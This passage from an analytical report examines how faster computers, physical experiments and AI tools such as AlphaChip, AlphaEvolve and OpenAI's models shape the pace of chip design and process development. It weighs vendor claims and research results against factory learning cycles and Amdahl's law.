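| Circuit simulation of an analog design | CPUs, 40 days | CPUs and GPUs, 5 days | 8 | Synopsys, a software vendor |
| Circuit simulation of a memory design | CPUs, 29 days | CPUs and GPUs, 44 hours | 16 | Synopsys |
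| Electromagnetic analysis of a large design | CPUs | GPUs | up to 5 | Cadence, a software vendor |

The two users' results come from a Synopsys press release (2026), and the company presumably chose satisfied customers. The other Synopsys figures come from *Accelerating Product Design from Silicon to Systems with Synopsys Tools* (Gooch, 2026). Astera Labs' 3.5-fold speed-up is probably a better guide to what an ordinary customer can expect than the vendor's 16-fold, though the circuits differ. The press release also doesn't give the number of processors on each side of the comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the speed-up came from using more hardware.

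Applied Materials also reports early results showing a potential 30-fold speed-up in quantum chemistry. That figure compares new commercial software on GPUs with open-source models on CPUs, so it reflects differences in both hardware and software. Cadence advertises gains of up to 80 times across its GPU software, but the one program it describes in detail was up to five times as fast as an equivalent CPU system, or a quarter of the cost for the same performance.

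These gains are much larger than those from a new generation of CPUs, but they come mainly from using GPUs instead. TSMC makes the B200 with a version of its 5 nm process, which entered volume production in 2020. One of the designs in Gooch's article, a receiver for a 3 nm chip, ran 18 times as fast on four GPUs. Older GPUs can also work on thousands of numbers at once, so an engineer without the latest model would still get part of the benefit.

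Much of the work also gains little from GPUs. Gooch acknowledges that tasks differ in how well they suit GPUs, and Nvidia says that logic simulation, formal verification and parts of layout still depend heavily on CPUs. Verification is the largest part of chip design, so the biggest speed-ups mostly apply to smaller parts of the work.

### Lithography and emulators

Computational lithography suits GPUs especially well because it repeats the same optical calculation across the whole chip. In 2024, TSMC began moving this work to Nvidia's cuLitho software. Nvidia said that 350 systems with H100 GPUs could replace 40,000 CPU systems. AnandTech's *NVIDIA's 'cuLitho' Computational Lithography Adopted By TSMC and Synopsys For Production Use* reports that in the two companies' tests, the software sped up the work 45-fold for masks with curved shapes and almost 60-fold for conventional ones.

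TSMC's involvement makes these figures more believable than a vendor's own, and competitors report large gains too. Danping Peng of Siemens, which sells rival software, reported a gain of more than 20 times for inverse lithography in Peng (2024), *A Tale of Three Trends*. Inverse lithography software works backwards from the pattern wanted on the wafer to the best mask.

The speed-up that GPUs give Synopsys's lithography software has also grown, from 5 times in 2023 to 15 times in 2024 and 30 times in 2025, according to Gooch. New GPUs alone would bring far less than a sixfold gain in two years, so much of the gain probably came from better programming.

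Peng says that GPUs, together with machines that can draw curved masks quickly, overcame the main obstacles to inverse lithography. Chipmakers therefore use some of the added computing to make better masks rather than to finish sooner. In a 2026 presentation, Synopsys showed that the time the calculations take is rising exponentially, with each new node needing more computing and longer runs.

Emulators, the racks of reprogrammable chips that imitate an unfinished design, give the largest speed-up, and they don't need the newest process either. Synopsys's ZeBu-200 emulator, introduced in 2025, uses AMD's VP1902 chip, which TSMC makes with a 7 nm process that had been in volume production since 2018. Engineers can use the emulator to check designs for 3 nm or 2 nm. Newer reprogrammable chips still help because each holds more of the design. Signals travel slowly between chips, so a design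 spread over fewer of them runs faster.

### Amdahl's law

A calculation that runs 40 times as fast doesn't make a project 40 times as short. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to the rule that describes this. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of a project and becomes *k* times as fast, the project takes

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*

of its original time. Suppose the step takes 20% of the project and becomes 40 times as fast. The project then takes 0.8 + 0.2/40 = 0.805 of its original time, so it is 19.5% shorter. An infinitely fast computer would make it 20% shorter.

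Most of the time saved comes from the first few multiples of speed. Astera Labs' 3.5-fold speedup would already shorten the same project by 14%. Whether a vendor's true speedup is 20-fold or 60-fold therefore makes little difference to the schedule, although it does affect the cost of the machines.

The example also assumes that everyone waits for the step to finish. When engineers do other work while a simulation runs, a faster simulation may save no time. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*, Chris Mueth of Keysight, which makes design software and test equipment, says the biggest bottlenecks are now the workflows around complex systems, which still involve many manual steps. Intel's IT department reports cutting 19 weeks from the design work before the first silicon, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of faster servers from that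 of better software and management.

The same law limits how much a single program can gain from more cores. If 0.013% of Intel's device simulation had to run on one core at a time, that alone would explain why 20,000 cores took a day instead of a quarter of one. Even an unlimited number of cores would then need about 17 hours. An unlimited number of half-speed cores would need about 35 hours, so no quantity of them could match the original cluster. Intel's times are round numbers, and some of the loss probably came from cores exchanging data, so the exact limit is uncertain. But even a tiny part of a program that can't be divided is enough to make fast cores valuable.

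### When more machines are not enough

To show that a project needs the newest chips, a company would have to find a job that delays the schedule and that no affordable number of older machines can finish in time. The jobs in Intel's tests that were hard to split up might qualify, but the newer cores saved less than two and a half hours per run on those jobs.

Memory can be a stricter limit than speed. According to Intel's white paper, a server from 2004–2005 held at most 16 gigabytes. A job that needs more can't run on such a machine, however many the company owns, unless programmers find a way to split it. A single server processor from 2023 supports up to 4,000 gigabytes, but processors from 2013 already supported at least 768. Memory would therefore rule out twenty-year-old machines for many jobs, but ten-year-old ones for far fewer.

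Electricity is another constraint. The power capacity of Intel's data centres grew from 50 megawatts in 2012 to 133 in 2025, while its design computing grew 19-fold from 2012 to 2024. If power capacity had grown in step with computing, it would have reached almost a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The comparison is rough because the power figures describe what the buildings can supply, and they include offices and factories. Still, a company that relied on old machines could run out of power and space before it ran out of money for servers.

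Licence fees make old machines less attractive even when the machines are free. Companies need a licence for each running job, so a job that finishes sooner frees its licence for the next one. At Achuthan's ratio, each $1 of servers comes with $4 of licences. If new cores are 1.4 times as fast, $2.86 of licences will cover the same work, which saves $1.14, more than the servers cost. Adding slower cores instead would require more licences.

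These costs give companies good reason to replace servers regularly, but they don't lead Intel to use only the latest ones. Intel's *Efficiency through IT Hardware, Software & Process*, a slide deck with figures up to 2019, gives four years as the replacement cycle that best balances the costs. Intel therefore chooses to design its newest processors partly on machines several years old.

### Estimating the effect of computing on progress

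Timings of individual jobs don't show how much computing has contributed to better chips. Neil Thompson of MIT, who also co-wrote the study of specialised chips, tried to measure computing's contribution in five other areas, including weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding. In Zewe (2022), *MIT Expert on Powerful Computers and Innovation*, Thompson explains that he and two colleagues measured computing power directly because spending figures don't reflect how much more computing each dollar buys over time. They attributed 49% to 94% of the improvement to computing, depending on the area. In weather forecasting, ten times as much computing made three-day temperature forecasts more accurate by a third of a degree.

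Chip design was not one of the five areas, and the percentages don't carry over to it because a chip has to work when a factory makes it, while a weather forecast is just a calculation. Thompson also stresses that returns diminish, so going from no computer to one helps far more than going from 100 to 101. Computing power still explained a large share of the progress in the areas he studied because it grew so much. Some of the credit belongs to users, who had to keep redesigning their programs to take advantage of the added power.

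Computing and performance both rise steadily, as research effort and transistor counts do, so it is hard to tell in any such study whether one causes the other. Thompson's best evidence of cause and effect comes from sudden changes. When the American weather service installed a much larger computer, its forecasts improved sharply. Forecasters also test whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before they pay for a faster machine.

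According to Intel's records, its design computing grew 2.7-fold between 2014 and 2018, while its 10 nm process fell years behind schedule. The extra computing wasn't enough to keep the process on time, but it may have prevented a longer delay. Intel may also have bought some of it because the work had become harder, so the records don't isolate the effect of computing on progress.

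## Steps in chip development that need physical experiments

Much of process development happens in a factory, where engineers have to make test wafers, measure them and raise the yield (the share of chips that work). Computers help mainly by reducing the number of wafers engineers need. The need for factory work is one likely reason extra computing did not keep Intel's 10 nm process on schedule.

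### One learning cycle

To develop a new process, engineers choose settings for every manufacturing step, make wafers with test circuits, measure the results, change the settings and start again. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor Process Development* puts one learning cycle at three months for advanced chips of the 2010s, with two months to process the wafers and one to measure them and prepare the next batch. Each cycle costs $45–50 million, and a process typically needs 8 to 12 cycles before production can start. Run one after another, the cycles would take two to three years and cost $360–600 million.

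The article promotes simulation software from Coventor, a company that benefits if experiments look expensive. Still, the total is small compared with the $10 billion or more that TechInsights' *Cost, Cycle Time, and Carbon-Aware TCAD Development of New Technologies* gives for all research and development on a leading-edge node.

Processing is slow because an advanced chip needs 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. Factories take an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer of the chip's pattern, and newer chips have more layers. A wafer therefore spent about 40 days in the factory at 28 nm and 80–85 days at 7 nm. If measurement and analysis add a month to each cycle, a team could fit about ten cycles into two years at 28 nm, but only six at 7 nm.

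In practice the cycles overlap. Cadence describes engineers adjusting a process every one to three months and making a new test chip about once a year. They can also test several variants at once, but a Coventor executive said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Faster Time To Yield* that a development group might get only 50 wafers a day for experiments.

Wafers spend much of their time in the factory waiting for machines. They usually travel in lots of 25, and each wafer waits at every step until the whole lot has finished. Chipmakers could process wafers much faster by paying for spare machines, though these would often stand idle.

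Computers can shorten part of the third month, but much of that month is also physical work. Gottscho (2024), in *Big data, little data, and virtual twins*, gives figures for checking the shape of a deep, narrow hole after an etching or deposition step. Preparing the sample takes half an hour, imaging it with an electron microscope takes 12 to 120 hours, and processing the images takes 1 to 24 hours. In the slowest case, image processing is about a sixth of the total. Gottscho, an executive at the equipment maker Lam Research, expects more from a new instrument that measures the hole in real time, which he says could make the cycle a hundred times shorter. Even if the third month were eliminated entirely, eight learning cycles would take 16 months.

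### Defects, yield and new materials

Every manufacturing step has to work almost perfectly. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in 1,000, only 37% of the chips would work (0.999^1000 = 0.37). For a yield of 90%, each step could ruin only about one chip in 10,000. Engineers may have to make tens of thousands of chips to notice a fault that rare, and a simulation includes only the faults they already know how to model.

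Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI And Engineering Expertise In The Fab* gives an example from Tokyo Electron, another equipment maker. After a cleaning step, its engineers found a ring of tiny spots on their wafers, which an electron microscope confirmed were watermarks. They built a model around two equations and worked out that droplets of the alcohol used for drying were absorbing moisture from the air. The marks formed a ring because the air at the centre was too dry for this to matter and the droplets at the edge evaporated too quickly. The engineers changed the airflow and the marks went away. The model probably saved them a lot of trial and error, and one built around two equations is unlikely to need the newest chips, but they needed real wafers to discover the problem.

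Before engineers can use a better recipe in production, they also have to show that it doesn't contaminate the equipment and that it gives the same result every time, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *An Introduction To Virtual Semiconductor Process Evaluation*. New materials require further work. For example, *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* reports that the properties of a photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the pattern forms, limit which process settings work. A factory that changes its photoresist may therefore have to tune several steps again.

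### Engineers against algorithms

Developing even a single etching step can take around a hundred experiments, each costing more than $1,000. Its recipe combines settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, which may have trillions of possible combinations.

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research tested whether algorithms could find a good recipe more cheaply than engineers. They created a game in which players chose 11 settings to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, using a simulator instead of a laboratory. The result had to meet six targets, such as the width of the hole and the amount of protective mask left over. Players paid a notional $1,000 for each recipe and another $1,000 for each batch of recipes, in line with real costs. A random recipe had about a 1 in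 33,000 chance of meeting the targets.

Three senior and three junior process engineers took part. The winner, a senior engineer, met the targets for $105,000. The juniors spent about twice as much as the seniors for the same progress. The engineers usually changed one or two settings at a time. They made quick progress at first, then struggled to meet all six targets at once.

Kanarik and colleagues compared the engineers with three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. It balances testing recipes that look promising against testing those whose results are uncertain. They ran each version 100 times without giving it any prior knowledge of etching, and stopped runs that reached $105,000 without meeting the targets. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. They let one of the others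 continue, and it met the targets at a cost of $739,000.

The algorithms then received the winning engineer's early results and a narrower range of settings to search. With this help, the best algorithm met the targets for a median total of $52,000, including the engineer's share of the cost. The results depended heavily on the timing of the handover. At the earliest handover, all three algorithms still lost to the engineer more often than they won. At the latest handovers, the engineer had already spent money on fine-tuning that the algorithms did better.

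A shortage of data seems to have held the algorithms back more than a shortage of computing power. A faster computer would not have given them more results to learn from, although one of the three used a simpler model to save calculation time.

The combined method probably more than halved the number of experiments. Each recipe costs $2,000 when an algorithm tests one per batch, and $1,250 when an engineer tests four at a time. The time saved may be smaller, because the algorithm needed each result before choosing the next recipe.

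These numbers warrant caution because they come from a simulator, which the researchers used partly to avoid the variation in real wafers, machines and measuring instruments. They adjusted the simulator until it reproduced real etching qualitatively, which is a weaker standard than predicting exact dimensions. The $105,000 benchmark also comes from one attempt by one person. Keren Kanarik later told Semiconductor Engineering that Lam was applying the combined method to real wafers and that this work supported the method, but she didn't say how many experiments it had saved.

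### Automated experiments and digital twins

*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment on real wafers, in which an algorithm tuned an industrial laser that cuts finished wafers into separate chips. Some of the team worked for ASMPT, whose machine they used. The algorithm chose 11 settings, a technician ran the machine and measured the cuts, and the results went back into the algorithm.

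On bare silicon, the search took 109 rounds, three wafers and about three weeks. An expert typically needs two to four weeks to adapt the process to a new product, so the algorithm saved skilled labour but not much time. Measuring chip strength means breaking at least ten chips for each side, so to reduce this testing the researchers relied on optical inspection for the first 94 rounds and broke chips only in the last 15.

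The second test used production wafers, which have extra layers of metal and insulation. The table shows how many wafers per hour the machine could cut at each combination of settings that met the quality limits.

| Who chose the settings | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|
| Expert, starting from a standard recipe | 3.01 |
| Algorithm | 2.81 |
| Algorithm, with its priorities changed afterwards (first version) | 3.25 |
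| Algorithm, with its priorities changed afterwards (second version) | 2.78 |
| Algorithm, then expert | 4.03 |

Leeftink and colleagues report a 34% gain in speed, but that figure matches only the last row of the table, where an expert refined the algorithm's solution. Before that refinement, the algorithm's solution was 7% slower than the expert's. As in the Lam game, combining human and algorithm worked best, though here the expert worked after the algorithm. Cutting up finished wafers is also much simpler than developing a whole process, in which a change to one step can upset many later ones.

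Other projects try to learn more from each experiment. *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025), from Argonne National Laboratory, studies a method that coats deep holes one atomic layer at a time. In the simplest case, two experiments were enough to predict the coating time needed to within 5%.

*Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (Jia, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calibrate a simulator of Bosch etching, which is used to make deep holes in silicon. The simulator depends on internal parameters that engineers can't read off the machine's settings, so the researchers adjusted these until the simulated holes matched a few real ones. A language model suggested values at the start, when there was little data. This could help with the weakness found in the Lam game, where the algorithms weren't given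 any knowledge of etching. The calibrated simulator could then predict the depth and wall angle of holes with other widths or numbers of etching cycles. But the researchers had to calibrate it separately for each recipe, so it saves fewer experiments when engineers are still looking for the recipe.

Some laboratories have automated the experiments themselves. In *An Automated Magnetron Sputtering Chamber for Ferroelectric Thin Film Deposition* (2026), an algorithm chooses the settings for each new film, but a person still loads and removes every sample. *Autonomous epitaxial atomic-layer synthesis via real-time computer vision of electron diffraction* (2026) describes a fully autonomous system that monitors each film as it grows and varies three settings. Its developers see chip factories as a promising use, but they have demonstrated it only in a laboratory.

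Chipmakers are also building digital twins, computer models of a process that engineers keep updating with measurements from real wafers. In September 2026, STMicroelectronics announced a centre near Milan for this work, with up to 250 staff. The company wants fewer learning cycles but says that "silicon validation will remain essential" (Design & Reuse, *ST is transforming semiconductor R&D*). It plans to run trials until the end of 2027 and then take three to five years to introduce the new methods, so it may not know how many cycles the centre saves until the early 2030s.

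### How many experiments simulation can replace

Optimists expect much larger savings. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, argues that development could soon take a third of the time. Chen writes that design problems that used to take weeks or even a whole quarter to fix now often take days.

Cutting development time to a third is plausible for design but much harder for a manufacturing process. A two-year process development would have to finish in eight months. If processing the wafers takes two months per cycle, eight months allows at most four cycles, even with instant measurements. Process development usually takes 8 to 12 cycles, so simulation would have to replace at least half of them.

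The best reported saving is smaller. The Coventor executive says one customer used simulation to find a better sequence of steps and cut nine months from its development. Each learning cycle takes three months, so the customer avoided three cycles, or between a quarter and three-eighths of the usual number. This is a vendor's account of a single customer, presumably a successful one, but there is no obvious reason to doubt that such a large saving was possible.

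Engineers don't necessarily need the newest chips to make such savings. By Gottscho's figures, testing a recipe in the laboratory takes half a day and costs $1,000, while simulating it takes eight minutes and costs 11 cents. A computer twice as fast would save only another four minutes. Lam has also used about 240,000 simulations to train a neural network that imitates the simulator and gives an answer in about a thousandth of a second.

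More computing could make the simulations more accurate. To save time, Kanarik and colleagues calculated the shape of the hole on a coarse grid with points 25 nm apart, which made the results vary by about 2 nm. Halving the spacing would require eight times as many points. If the cost rose in proportion, a simulated recipe would still cost less than a dollar, so a company could easily afford it on older machines. The missing physical parameters are a harder problem, because a finer grid doesn't supply them and engineers have to get them from real wafers.

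Simulations of individual atoms, like those Intel runs for future transistors, need far more computing. Faster machines might let engineers use these simulations to rule out more bad ideas before making any wafers. But SEMI, an industry association, points out that each new generation of chips is also more sensitive to small variations and needs more measurements and test wafers. Some of the benefit of better simulation therefore goes into keeping the number of experiments from rising.

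### The long development of extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Manufacturing machines can take much longer to develop than the processes that use them. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines can print finer patterns than earlier machines because they use light of a much shorter wavelength. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, dates the first relevant research to 1981. A consortium led by Intel hoped to have a machine ready for factories in 2004, but the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. The table lists the main setbacks VerWey describes.

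| Period | Setback | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Reviewers attack a proposal for US government funding | Doubt that chips would need such fine patterns |
| Mid-1990s | The US Department of Energy stops funding its EUV programme | Money |
| Early 2000s | Engineers find ways to print finer patterns with older machines | Less urgency |
| Mid-2000s | Masks have defects, optics wear out and photoresists aren't good enough | Engineering |
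| Until the mid-2010s | The light source is too weak | Physics and engineering |
| 2012 | ASML, by then the only company developing the machines, runs short of cash | Money |

The light source was probably the hardest problem. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, which absorb most of it. Less than 1% of the light that enters the optics reaches the wafer, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* (2013). With a weak source, a machine prints too few wafers per hour to be worth buying.

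Engineers tried water as a source of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light before they turned to tin, an ASML executive recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV*. A modern machine fires lasers at 50,000 tiny drops of tin every second. In 2014, light sources produced about 10–15 watts, and the goal was 250. Companies and governments had already spent $15–20 billion on EUV by then, according to Nanowerk (2014). Engineers had reached 250 watts by 2017, which Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) attributes to "careful development of minute details".

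More money in the 1990s might have brought EUV forward, but money alone would not have been enough to finish it quickly. Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML in 2012, partly in exchange for shares, and the first products still took another seven years.

VerWey doesn't list a lack of computing among the unsolved problems of the mid-2000s. Better simulations of the tin plasma might have spared engineers some failed designs, but the engineers would still have had to build the source and make it run reliably. Computers may even have delayed EUV by making it less urgent. Computational lithography helped older machines print patterns otherwise too fine for them, and chipmakers split the most difficult patterns over several exposures. Repeating exposures was slow, though. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older machines and nine with EUV.

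Chipmakers also have to wait for ASML to build and deliver each machine. Each one contains 100,000 parts, weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 shipping containers.

Once installed, such a machine can speed up later research. Michael Lercel of ASML estimated that EUV would cut at least a month from the 80–85 days that a 7 nm wafer spent in the factory. ASML sells the machines, and early ones were slow, so the estimate may be optimistic. If it is right, engineers could fit almost nine learning cycles into two years instead of six. They would gain as much if computers eliminated the entire month of measurement and analysis.

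## Chips designed with the help of AI

The factory limits how quickly a manufacturing process can improve. But a chip design is only data until tape-out, when it is sent to the factory, and engineers spend much of a project writing, correcting and rearranging that data. Faster computers do little to shorten this work. AI systems that take over part of it could greatly shorten it, or find designs the engineers would have missed.

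### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

Google's AlphaChip places the large parts of a chip, called macros, which are mostly blocks of memory. The standard cells, which are small ready-made gate layouts, sit around them. AlphaChip starts from the netlist, a list of all the parts and their connections. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 ways to place 1,000 parts on a grid of 1,000 squares. That number has more than 2,500 digits, so no computer can try every arrangement.

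*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced the method, treats the task like a one-player board game on a grid covering the chip's surface. The program learns through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score called the reward. At each turn, the state consists of the netlist, the positions of the macros already placed and the macro to place next. The action is to put that macro in one of the squares where it fits. A neural network gives each square a probability, and the program picks a square according to those probabilities.

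The program places the largest macros first. Once they all have positions, a conventional algorithm adds the standard cells in large clusters, treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. The program then receives its reward:

reward = −(wire length) − *a* × (congestion) − *b* × (density)

The program estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of connected points and adding up half the perimeter of each rectangle. Congestion measures how many wires need the same space, and density measures how tightly the parts are packed. The constants *a* and *b* set how much each matters. Training then adjusts the network so that choices from high-scoring layouts become more likely.

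This score takes far less time to compute than a full pass through the design software, which would give the chip's true speed and power consumption, so the program can try many thousands of layouts. But the score is an approximation, and a layout that scores well can still turn out badly. The reward also comes only after the last macro is placed, so the program gets only one number to learn from for a long series of choices. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) gives this as the reason AlphaChip needs so many attempts. It also notes that wire length leaves out much of what engineers care about, such as power delivery, and proposes learning the reward from experts' finished layouts instead.

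AlphaChip's main novelty was learning from earlier chips. Google first trains the network on other blocks (pre-training), then continues training it on the new block. The network represents each part by its connections instead of its name, so training on one block can help with another.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area. According to Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, existing methods needed experts and took several weeks. The two times aren't quite comparable, because the weeks include engineers' repeated checks with design software, while AlphaChip's layouts still have to go through the later stages of design.

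Outside researchers couldn't confirm the result. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, had written a favourable commentary for *Nature* in 2021, but he and his colleagues later rebuilt the missing parts of Google's published code and tested it. In their 2023 tests, commercial software and simulated annealing often did better than Google's method. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early on, it also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. An unpublished study inside Google had also favoured simulated annealing.

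The developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that Kahng's team hadn't run the method as published. They said the team had skipped pre-training, used half as many GPUs and a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped training too early, and tested outdated chips. The complaint about pre-training is serious because the method was supposed to learn from earlier chips. But Google didn't release a pre-trained network until September 2024, when *Nature* also published an addendum to the original paper.

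Cheng, Kahng and colleagues have revised *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) since that release, and it answers some of these objections. They add test designs for processes below 10 nm, train the released version both from scratch and starting from Google's network, and judge the layouts after commercial software has routed the wires. They also strengthen simulated annealing by running several searches at once and copying the most successful. They say nobody has yet confirmed that the method scales to larger designs or that the pre-training works as described. Outsiders can't easily check the pre-training claim because Google pre-trained on its own confidential chips.

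Google's continued use of AlphaChip is reasonable evidence that it works there. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says its layouts were used in three generations of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. It reports that AlphaChip placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of Trillium, with wires 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in the engineers' own layouts. Shorter wires reduce power use and signal delay, but these percentages don't measure the performance of the finished chips. They also don't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative, because Google compared it with its own engineers and not with the methods AlphaChip's critics favour.

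The gains don't multiply from one generation to the next, because each is measured against the engineers' layout of that generation's blocks. AlphaChip's wires were 3.2% shorter than the engineers' in one generation and 6.2% shorter two generations later, so their length relative to the engineers' fell by about 3% (0.938 / 0.968 = 0.97).

### Searching for smaller circuits

Other AI tools change the circuits themselves. Arithmetic circuits suit this approach because software can check whether a new version still gives the right answers, and because a chip may contain thousands of copies of the same adder or multiplier.

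In 2022, Nvidia described a reinforcement-learning system called PrefixRL, which designs the part of an adder that passes carries from one digit to the next. Its best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from commercial design software. Nvidia said its H100 contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model instead. The model proposes changes to code, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become examples for the next round. Google applied it to the code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which engineers had already optimised. AlphaEvolve found a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, and the TPU's designers confirmed that it was correct and added it to a forthcoming chip. But DeepMind acknowledged in its paper that the design software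 had independently found the same saving at a later stage. A language model had therefore improved a real chip's code, but the change probably made little difference to the chip.

OpenAI has since reported larger gains on Jalapeño, its first chip. In a November 2026 post, it described how its models improved the chip's arithmetic circuits. The fullest account is *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. OpenAI began in early 2025 with o3-mini, a small language model, and its models later redesigned circuits for adding, multiplying and converting numbers.

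The models could change things that ordinary design software takes as given, such as the order of additions and the placement of registers. A circuit that adds 16 products one after another needs 15 additions in a row. If it adds the products in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, it still needs 15 additions but only four layers of them. Registers hold intermediate results from one clock tick to the next. Using fewer registers saves space but leaves more work to finish within a single tick. Design software can simplify the logic between registers, but its ability to move them is limited if the code fixes their positions.

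Such changes are risky. A multiplier that produces its result after one clock tick instead of two may break a neighbouring circuit designed to read the result later. A removed register may have held a result while the next circuit was busy. Without it, the design could pass every ordinary test and still lose data when one part of the chip pauses. In OpenAI's later work with the chipmaker AMD, the models rewrote the code, and Synopsys's software therefore checked that each version behaved like the old one.

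The table shows the reported gains. The entries for Nvidia and Google repeat the figures above.

| What AI changed | Compared with | Gain | Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro positions in Google's Trillium | Google engineers' layouts | Wires 6.2% shorter | In use |
| 64-bit adder (Nvidia) | Commercial design software | 25% smaller | Similar circuits in the H100 |
| TPU arithmetic circuit (AlphaEvolve) | Google's earlier code | Unneeded bits removed | Planned for a later TPU |
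| Jalapeño multiplier | Earlier design | 15% smaller, one clock tick instead of two | Working chips |
| Jalapeño adder | Earlier design | 15% smaller, same delay | Working chips |
| Parts of AMD's flagship GPU | Design refined over several years | Up to 14% | Some changes sent to the factory |
| Parts of AMD's next flagship CPU | AMD's design | Under 10% | Still in development |

AMD's figures combine power, performance and area, and neither company has published the separate amounts. The 14% is the best result for part of a chip, so the whole GPU won't necessarily be 14% better.

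For Jalapeño, OpenAI's team estimates that the changes cut the area of the standard cells by 13% in the vector unit, which works on lists of numbers, and by 10% in the matrix unit. A 13% saving leaves room for 15% more of the same circuits (1 / 0.87 = 1.15). That matches the density gain a typical chip gets from moving from 3 nm to 2 nm, but it applies to only one part of Jalapeño. On this evidence, AI can find worthwhile savings even in circuits that experts have worked on for a long time. People could have found the same savings, but it would have taken them weeks, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*.

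### A better chip and a faster project

Jalapeño is the best-documented case of AI helping with a complete leading-edge chip. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had taken nine months to reach tape-out, and *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reports that this was half the usual development time.

The design time depends on when one starts counting. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date the start of design work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which they still consider extremely fast. That would put tape-out in late 2025. OpenAI says in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that deployment will begin by the end of 2026, so making, testing and preparing the chip for use will have taken about a year, longer than the nine months OpenAI counts for the design.

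It is uncertain how much of the speed was due to AI. OpenAI also credits Broadcom, the experienced chip designer that turned OpenAI's design into silicon, and close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, was a co-author of the AlphaChip paper. Tom's Hardware wrote in June that it was unclear how extensively the companies had used AI, but OpenAI has since described the work in more detail. According to All About Circuits, Brockman told CNBC that the time OpenAI's models saved "was very surprising to us". But nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, and a well-funded company in a hurry would probably have beaten the industry's usual schedule anyway.

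On three large language models, the finished chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at peak output, and completed a request in 28% to 60% of the time those systems took. OpenAI ran the comparisons on a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, whose staff visited OpenAI's laboratory. The figures use each chip's official power rating.

The 10–13% of area that AI saved in two kinds of unit is useful, but it can explain only a modest part of that lead. TSMC makes Jalapeño with its newer 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, while the Nvidia chips use versions of 5 nm. TSMC has advertised that 3 nm uses about a third less power than 5 nm at the same speed. If that applied to the whole chip, it alone would multiply the work done per watt by about 1.5. The true effect is smaller, because Nvidia uses an improved 5 nm process and memory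 benefits less. OpenAI attributes much of the lead to an architecture built only for running language models, which moves less data around the chip.

### Agents that design whole circuits

Engineers chose the circuits that AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's models improved, and experts checked the results. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps using other software, could in principle take a design from specification to layout by itself. Design Conductor, the system from Krishna, Krishna and Chin's company, took 12 hours to turn a 219-word specification into the layout of a small processor. The layout was based on an academic model of a 7 nm process, so no factory could have made it.

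OpenAI tested successive models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In separate tasks, the models improved the existing code and wrote a new processor from a description. Any design that failed the tests or took up more than 16 times the original area scored zero, and OpenAI ranked the rest by instructions completed per clock tick and estimated clock speed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the higher average on both processors at similar amounts of text, and most models did better when writing a new processor than when improving the existing code. Leiphone points out that a new design could leave out some of the original's features, that the area limit was generous, and that the speed estimates didn't include the wiring.

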